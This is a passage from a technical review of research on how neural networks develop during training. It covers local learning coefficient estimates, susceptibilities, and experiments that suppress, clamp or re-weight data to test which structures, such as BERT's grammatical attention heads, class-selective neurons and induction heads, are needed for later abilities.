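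Their explanation uses singular value decomposition, which Saxe and colleagues applied to a table of items and properties. Here the rows would be tokens and the columns contexts, and each mode would be a pattern in which some contexts make some tokens more likely. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities if the model has learned the pattern. Nobody can compute the full table, so Gordon and colleagues infer the modes from the clusters. Their argument makes it plausible that the clusters are traces of learned patterns, but it doesn't match any particular cluster to a particular mode.

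Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders trained on the 70-million-weight Pythia model. Because that model is larger than the one the clusters came from, an unmatched cluster might reflect a difference between the two methods or between the two models. The clusters also remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so they aren't peculiar to the smallest one.

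This study examines only the trained model, but its theory predicts that the response to a pattern is close to zero before the model learns the pattern and grows afterwards. Repeating the measurement on Pythia's public checkpoints could therefore show when the model learned hundreds of patterns without a labelled test for each, although it would require running the sampler at every checkpoint.

### An agent that learns to find cheese

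*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. It replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the highest reward possible and the reward the agent earns on average. The paper proves a version of the free-energy formula for regret, under conditions that hold when actions have predictable results and the network can represent the best strategy.

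They tested it on a mouse that searches for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells, controlled by a network with 15 convolutional layers, a type common in image recognition. In one set-up, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The mouse went through three phases during training. It first moved up or left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally, it went straight to wherever the cheese was. Between phases, regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC rose sharply.

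This test is cleaner than the one on language models in one respect, because Elliott and colleagues identified the phases without using the LLC. They compared the agent's behaviour with strategies they had defined, and they could calculate the regret exactly because the grid has only 14,520 possible starting states. Across 25 seeds, the LLC estimate for the first phase was consistently around 28. In the third phase it drifted down in every run, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. As in the regression model, the network seems to have kept simplifying after it had learned the task.

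### Bayesian theory and a single training run

Singular learning theory describes how probability spreads over all possible weights as data accumulate. Gradient descent instead changes one set of weights step by step, and it can't jump to a distant region when that region becomes preferable. The theory therefore doesn't prove that a training run has stages, and Elliott and colleagues call the exact relation between the two processes an open challenge.

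Defenders reply that both kinds of learning depend on the geometry of the same loss. Hoogland and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhongtian Chen and co-authors in which small autoencoders went through rapid transitions under both, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. This supports the analogy in a very small network. For transformers, the theory is best seen as the motivation for measuring the LLC, and the value of the measurements has to be shown separately. The fall in the LLC during LR3 and LR4 was unexpected under either theory, which is a reason to give the data more weight than the analogy.

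### Checkpoints that aren't at a minimum

The LLC is defined for weights at a local minimum of the loss, but in the middle of training the loss is still falling. A sampler that starts from a checkpoint from this period may move to nearby weights with lower loss. If the average sampled loss is lower than the checkpoint's, the LLC estimate is negative, although a true LLC never is.

A strong enough pull towards the checkpoint prevents this, and Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training. They say they have no theoretical explanation for why the method works away from a minimum. They suggest that the checkpoint may sit at a minimum of some other function that changes during training.

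A strong pull toward the minimum also makes the estimate depend partly on how steep the loss is. The losses x² + y² and 100x² + 100y² both have an LLC of 1, but with nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the estimate is about 0.30 for the first and 0.98 for the second. The first estimate is low because the pull keeps the sampler so close to the minimum that the loss hardly rises. This may matter a great deal in a real network, where most directions could be shallow. The language model has 3.4 million weights, so its LLC could be as high as 1.7 million, but the changes in the table add up to only about 58.

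The LLC estimate measures more than steepness. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues compared it with standard measures of curvature, which fell from about step 20,000 while the LLC estimate was still rising. The curvature measures also missed three of the four stage boundaries.

### Sampler settings

If the sampler's steps are too large, the losses explode, and if they are too small, the chains end before the estimate settles. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, a chain may escape to a better minimum. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, so Hoogland and colleagues tried a grid of settings on the final checkpoint and then checked the best ones on some earlier ones. They plot the running estimate for each chain to catch these failures.

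They also reset the random numbers before each checkpoint, so that every checkpoint receives the same sequence of noise and batches. This smooths the curve and makes differences between checkpoints easier to see, but it also means that a smooth curve is little evidence of a precise estimate. In the regression model, repeating the estimate with different random numbers gave an average standard deviation of 4.2. An error that large would make the language model's fall of 1.57 in LM3 doubtful, although the two models use different settings. The appearance of the same stage in all five seeds is better evidence than the single curve.

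The boundaries depend on further choices, including the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. Once these are fixed, the program needs no human judgement, but different choices could produce a different number of stages. A sensible check is to vary these choices and keep only the boundaries that remain.

### Small models and the question of generalisation

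The stages were found in networks with about 52,000 and 3.4 million weights, and the clusters in one with 14 million. Amber has 6.7 billion, about 2,000 times as many as the 3.4-million-weight language model. According to Hoogland and colleagues, the compute needed to estimate the LLC grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so estimating it for larger models is possible in principle. It is harder to know whether those models have clear stages. A large model learns many things at once, and if their timings overlap, the total LLC could rise smoothly, just as many small jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve. Refined LLCs and susceptibilities might separate these overlapping changes, but the studies that follow these measures through training use the small language model.

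Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, made a more fundamental criticism in 2023. He argued that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, meaning why they do well on examples they weren't trained on. According to the theory, Bayesian learning favours weights with a low learning coefficient among those that fit the data. But the coefficient depends on how a network's weights translate into a function. If a sensible rule and an absurd one both fit the training data, someone could design a network in which many different weights produce the absurd rule and few produce the sensible one. The theory would then predict that Bayesian learning favours the absurd rule. It leaves unexplained why the opposite holds in real networks.

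The theory relates the learning coefficient to a Bayesian learner's expected error on new examples when the learner has a great deal of data. But this doesn't answer Skalse's question of why the networks people use suit the data they encounter. His criticism matters less for the search for stages, because a researcher can use the LLC to choose which checkpoints to examine without believing that a low LLC explains good performance.

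## Experiments that change the training run

Estimating the LLC, probing a layer and training a crosscoder do not change the training run. Observation alone can establish that one structure formed before another, perhaps in every seed, but not that the second depended on the first.

The linear networks studied by Saxe and colleagues learn the stronger of two modes first in every run that starts from similar small weights, but the formula for each mode's learning curve contains only that mode's own strength and starting value. The weaker mode therefore doesn't depend on the stronger one, and it would follow the same curve if a researcher removed the stronger mode from the training data.

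Suppose structure A usually forms before ability B. To test whether B depends on A, a researcher has to change the run and let training continue. She can suppress A, delay it, bring it forward or supply it ready-made, and different relationships between A and B would lead to different results.

| Relationship | If she suppresses A | If she brings A forward |
|---|---|---|
| B depends on A | B comes late or not at all | B may come earlier |
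| B merely follows A | B appears as usual | B appears as usual |
| A and B compete | B comes earlier or is stronger | B comes later or is weaker |

Ablating part of a network at a checkpoint removes something the other weights have already adapted to, whereas changing the training run lets the rest of the network develop without that part.

### Attention that follows grammar

BERT contains attention heads that link grammatically related words. In "The dog chased a small cat", one head might attend from "cat" to "small" and another from "cat" to "chased". Researchers had shown that removing these heads from finished models did more damage than removing other heads. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues considered this weak evidence in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), because removing a part can damage a finished network even if it never needed that part to learn.

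They trained BERT from three seeds on books and Wikipedia. At each checkpoint, they treated the attention of the specialised heads as a guess at which word each word is grammatically attached to. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words for which the guess is right, so three correct guesses in a six-word sentence give 0.5. They measured grammatical ability with the sentence pairs of BLiMP. To date a change in either score f, they looked for the step t at which its curve bends upward most sharply, which is the step that maximises

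[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

For example, if the scores at three evenly spaced checkpoints were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40, the value at the middle checkpoint would be the second increase minus the first, or 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26.

The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS spiked at the start of the drop and then levelled off, and the BLiMP score turned upward later in the drop. Both changes also appeared with continuous measures, so they weren't artifacts of the scoring. The order suggests that the attention heads made the grammatical gains possible, but across seeds, models with higher UAS weren't better at grammar.

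Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

The researchers added up the strongest attention between the two words in each linked pair, then multiplied the sum by λ to get the penalty. A positive λ discourages such attention and a negative λ encourages it. For example, if a passage has 500 linked pairs, the strongest attention averages 0.5, and λ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.25. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

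| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attention to grammar encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Discouraged until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Discouraging the structure throughout training removed the sudden improvement in grammar, which supports the idea that the improvement depends on the structure. Encouraging it left the grammar score unchanged and made everything else worse, which suggests that the structure competes with something useful. The loss curves also suggest competition. When the researchers suppressed the structure, the loss dropped suddenly at about step 6,000, much earlier than usual. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning an alternative strategy that depends less on how close words are to one another.

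They then varied how long the suppression lasted. Ending it at step 3,000 made the UAS spike earlier and larger, while longer suppression delayed and weakened the spike. If they ended it after the alternative strategy had formed, the spike never came, although the damage to the model was limited. Ending the suppression in the middle of that earlier transition produced the worst models. Ending it later also left less time to train without suppression before step 100,000, but the pattern was the same when the models were compared 50,000 steps after suppression ended.

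The suppressed models still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing gives 0.5, which weakens the claim that the structure is necessary for grammar. Chen and colleagues also accept that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. The words grammatically linked to a missing word are often the best clues to it, so the penalty withholds information as well as preventing specialisation. Penalising attention between equally many unrelated word pairs would show how much of the harm comes from the penalty itself.

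Brief suppression lowered the loss by only 0.02, and Chen and colleagues report that this benefit was no longer significant in longer runs. The suppression may therefore speed up training without improving the final model.

### Neurons that prefer one category

Class-selective neurons in image networks are the usual example of a leftover from early training, but many tests of their importance used only finished networks. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that ablating single neurons in a trained network lowered accuracy on particular categories but had little effect on overall accuracy. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing a neuron tended to matter less the more selective it was. The rank correlation was −0.428 and came mostly from the early layers. When other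 researchers ablated many neurons together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) attributes the disagreement to redundancy, since other neurons can compensate for a missing one.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested selectivity by changing training instead. They scored each neuron with

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

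where m is its average activity for its favourite category and r its average for the rest. A neuron that averages 3 for its favourite and 1 for the others scores 0.5. They added this score, averaged over neurons, to the loss:

new loss = usual loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selectivity. They trained 20 copies with different seeds at each setting. Penalizing selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by over 2%. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, it cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. The penalty also reduced selectivity in combinations of neurons, so the networks had not simply moved it there from single neurons.

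This shows that a network can classify pictures well without selective neurons, but not why networks develop them. To investigate why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed selectivity through training in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, which has four successive groups of layers, for 90 epochs on ImageNet photographs. Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch. It fell again within about five epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

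They next ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, this reduced accuracy by a larger proportion in early epochs than in later ones, though the trend was less clear in the second group. However, in these three groups, ablating neurons at random reduced accuracy more at every epoch, so the selective neurons were never the most important ones.

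The main experiment penalised selectivity in the first three groups, starting at different points in training, with α at −20. This is a strong penalty, because an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, and a network guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 categories has a loss of 6.9.

| Penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 and never removed | Much lower accuracy, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
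| From any of epochs 1 to 5 and never removed | About the same accuracy as without a penalty |
| For the first four epochs only | Full recovery by about epoch 20 |

The experiment by Ranadive and colleagues is the clearest test of the claim that studying only a finished network can mislead. An analyst who ablated the selective neurons in the early layers of a trained ResNet-50 would find that they matter less than randomly chosen neurons, and might conclude that they had never mattered. But when the researchers varied the epoch in which they started a penalty on selectivity, they found that it was harmful in the first epoch and nearly harmless afterwards. They call the remaining neurons a vestige of early training, which fits this result.

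The conclusion that early selectivity is necessary for successful training is too strong. A network penalized for selectivity for four epochs recovered once the penalty ended, so missing the early peak did no lasting harm by itself. The strength of the penalty also matters. With α at −1, a penalty applied from epoch 0 made little difference, which explains why Leavitt and Morcos could suppress selectivity throughout training.

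The timing may not be specific to selectivity either. Ranadive and colleagues cite Golatkar and colleagues, who found that adding or removing other penalties after the early phase had little effect on performance. Smaller versions of ResNet also performed poorly with a penalty from epoch 0, although their first two groups of layers had no early peak to suppress. The experiment needs a control that penalises some other property equally strongly from the start.

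It is also unclear why selectivity appears so early. Early and late layers had high CKA similarity in the first few epochs. The researchers suggest that the whole network is nearly linear at that stage and learns a crude shortcut that the later layers reuse. The high similarity is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Supplying part of a circuit ready-made

A penalty may change a network in ways that the researcher didn't intend. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened more directly. Throughout training, they replaced chosen activations with the values that a finished part of the circuit would produce, and let gradient descent train the rest of the network. They call this clamping and compare it to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control particular nerve cells with light.

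The transformer had two layers and no MLPs. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of them, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could succeed only by copying from the context. At first it learned to choose between the two labels in view, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. After a long plateau the loss fell suddenly, induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

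Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. In the finished model, ablating either the strongest one or the other seven reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point. The researchers then trained models with only one working head in the second layer from the start. Every head could learn the task alone, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore speed up learning, although the finished model could do without them.

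To explain the plateau, Singh and colleagues used a small model in which several quantities must be learned together. In a simplified version, three numbers a, b and c must multiply to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc

Suppose a model learns three numbers, a, b and c, by gradient descent on the loss ½(1 − abc)². The gradient for a has size (1 − abc)bc, which is about 0.01 if all three numbers start at 0.1. If b and c are clamped at 1, it is 0.9, or about 90 times larger, and a approaches its target along a smooth curve with no plateau. This suggests that a researcher can break down a sudden change by clamping more and more of the circuit until what remains is learned smoothly, then treating that remainder as a single part.

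Singh and colleagues studied a network with one working induction head by clamping different combinations of the first layer, the induction head's matching step and its copying of the label during training.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention pattern of a first-layer head | Everything else | Much the same |
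| First layer | Matching and copying | A sharper fall, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

They concluded that the sudden change probably comes from the network learning three parts together: the first layer, matching and copying. Most earlier accounts had treated copying as easy and concentrated on matching.

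Experiments that changed the training data supported the division between matching and copying. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the sudden fall in the full network's loss, so the timing of the fall alone couldn't have shown which part was responsible.

The method is artificial because the clamped parts are perfect from the first step, whereas in an ordinary run each part has to learn from the others' poor early output. The researchers also judged by eye whether a curve was smooth enough to count as one part. The task is far simpler than language, and Singh and colleagues suggest only as a possibility that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

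### Choosing data to produce a chosen structure

Researchers can also change a network's structure by changing its training data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) calculate which changes to the data should produce a desired structure. This is an early attempt at what Biderman and colleagues call design.

They start from susceptibilities, which measure how each head responds to each token. For small changes,

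change in structure = χ × change in data weights

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. Solving this equation backwards gives the change in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving more weight to text 1 changes head A by 2 and head B by 0, and that giving more weight to text 2 changes each head by 1. To change B by 1 and leave A alone, the researcher adds 1 to the weight of text 2 and subtracts 0.5 from the weight of text 1. Head A then changes by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

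The first experiment used the two-layer attention-only language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found stages. There, one main direction in the susceptibilities separates tokens that complete a repeated sequence from other tokens. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss weight of the tokens furthest along this direction by zero, one, two or four, and trained four models at each setting. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with zero weight, and formed earlier with double or quadruple weight. The unaltered models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models with quadruple weight often had three.

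The unaltered model had the lowest loss on the original text, so stronger induction heads didn't make the model better overall. Removing the induction tokens also changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention affected more than its target.

This result is less surprising than the mathematics might suggest, because there is little reason to expect a model to form induction heads if it is never rewarded for completing repeated sequences. A simple rule that marks repeated pairs of tokens might have worked as well. In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet edited the text by hand. Replacing runs of spaces with single spaces broke up the "spacing fin" from the earlier study of susceptibilities, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets produced a new fin for brackets.

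In the second experiment, a harder test, small transformers learned to tell whether a string of parentheses, such as "(()())", is properly nested. The training data left out strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A network can therefore fit the data either by tracking the nesting or by counting. Only the omitted strings distinguish the two rules, and a network that counts gets them wrong.

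Both rules have zero loss on the training data, so by the free-energy formula a Bayesian learner should prefer the one with the lower LLC. To find strings that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in models that had learned each rule. They predicted that strings that are correct except for two extra closing parentheses, such as "(())))", would raise the LLC of nesting more. They predicted that strings whose counts differ by two, and which have more closing than opening parentheses for much of their length, would raise the LLC of counting more. They added many strings of one type to the data and trained 100 new models on each version.

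| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings predicted to count against nesting | 0.004 |
| More strings predicted to count against counting | 0.497 |

In the second row all 100 models learned to count, as predicted, and the LLC of the nesting solutions had risen while that of the counting solutions hardly changed. The results in the third row also shifted in the intended direction, but the added strings lowered the LLC everywhere, most of all for nesting, when they were meant to raise it for the counting solutions. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for an equation that assumes small ones. The method therefore found data that made nesting more likely, though not certain, but it did not correctly predict how the data would work.

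### Cost and scale

Patterning takes a lot of compute. Training the small language model took about 15 million passes of a sample through the network, while calculating enough susceptibilities to re-weight its data took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. Wang and Murfet argue that this ratio falls as models grow. Training compute grows with the square of a model's size, because larger models also need more data, while the compute needed to measure a single checkpoint grows only in proportion to size. But that holds only for a fixed number of tokens, and re-weighting requires a score for each token of training data, so its compute would also grow with the square. They propose training another model to predict the scores with less compute, and applying the method only to short critical periods.

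Penalties and clamping take much less compute per run, but each comparison still needs several complete runs. Testing three seeds with and without a penalty requires six runs, and each further starting point or strength adds three more. This is practical for a small transformer or an image network, which explains why the language models in these experiments are BERT or smaller. The test that Yin and Steinhardt proposed, removing induction heads during training, would require several full runs on models large enough to develop function-vector heads as well.

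If a public release allows restarts, researchers can save compute by starting from a checkpoint just before the structure forms and changing only the training after it. They still have to train long enough after the intervention to see whether its effects last. Ranadive and colleagues would have reported lasting damage if they had stopped soon after lifting the four-epoch penalty, and Chen and colleagues' gain from brief suppression would have looked permanent if they had stopped at 100,000 steps.
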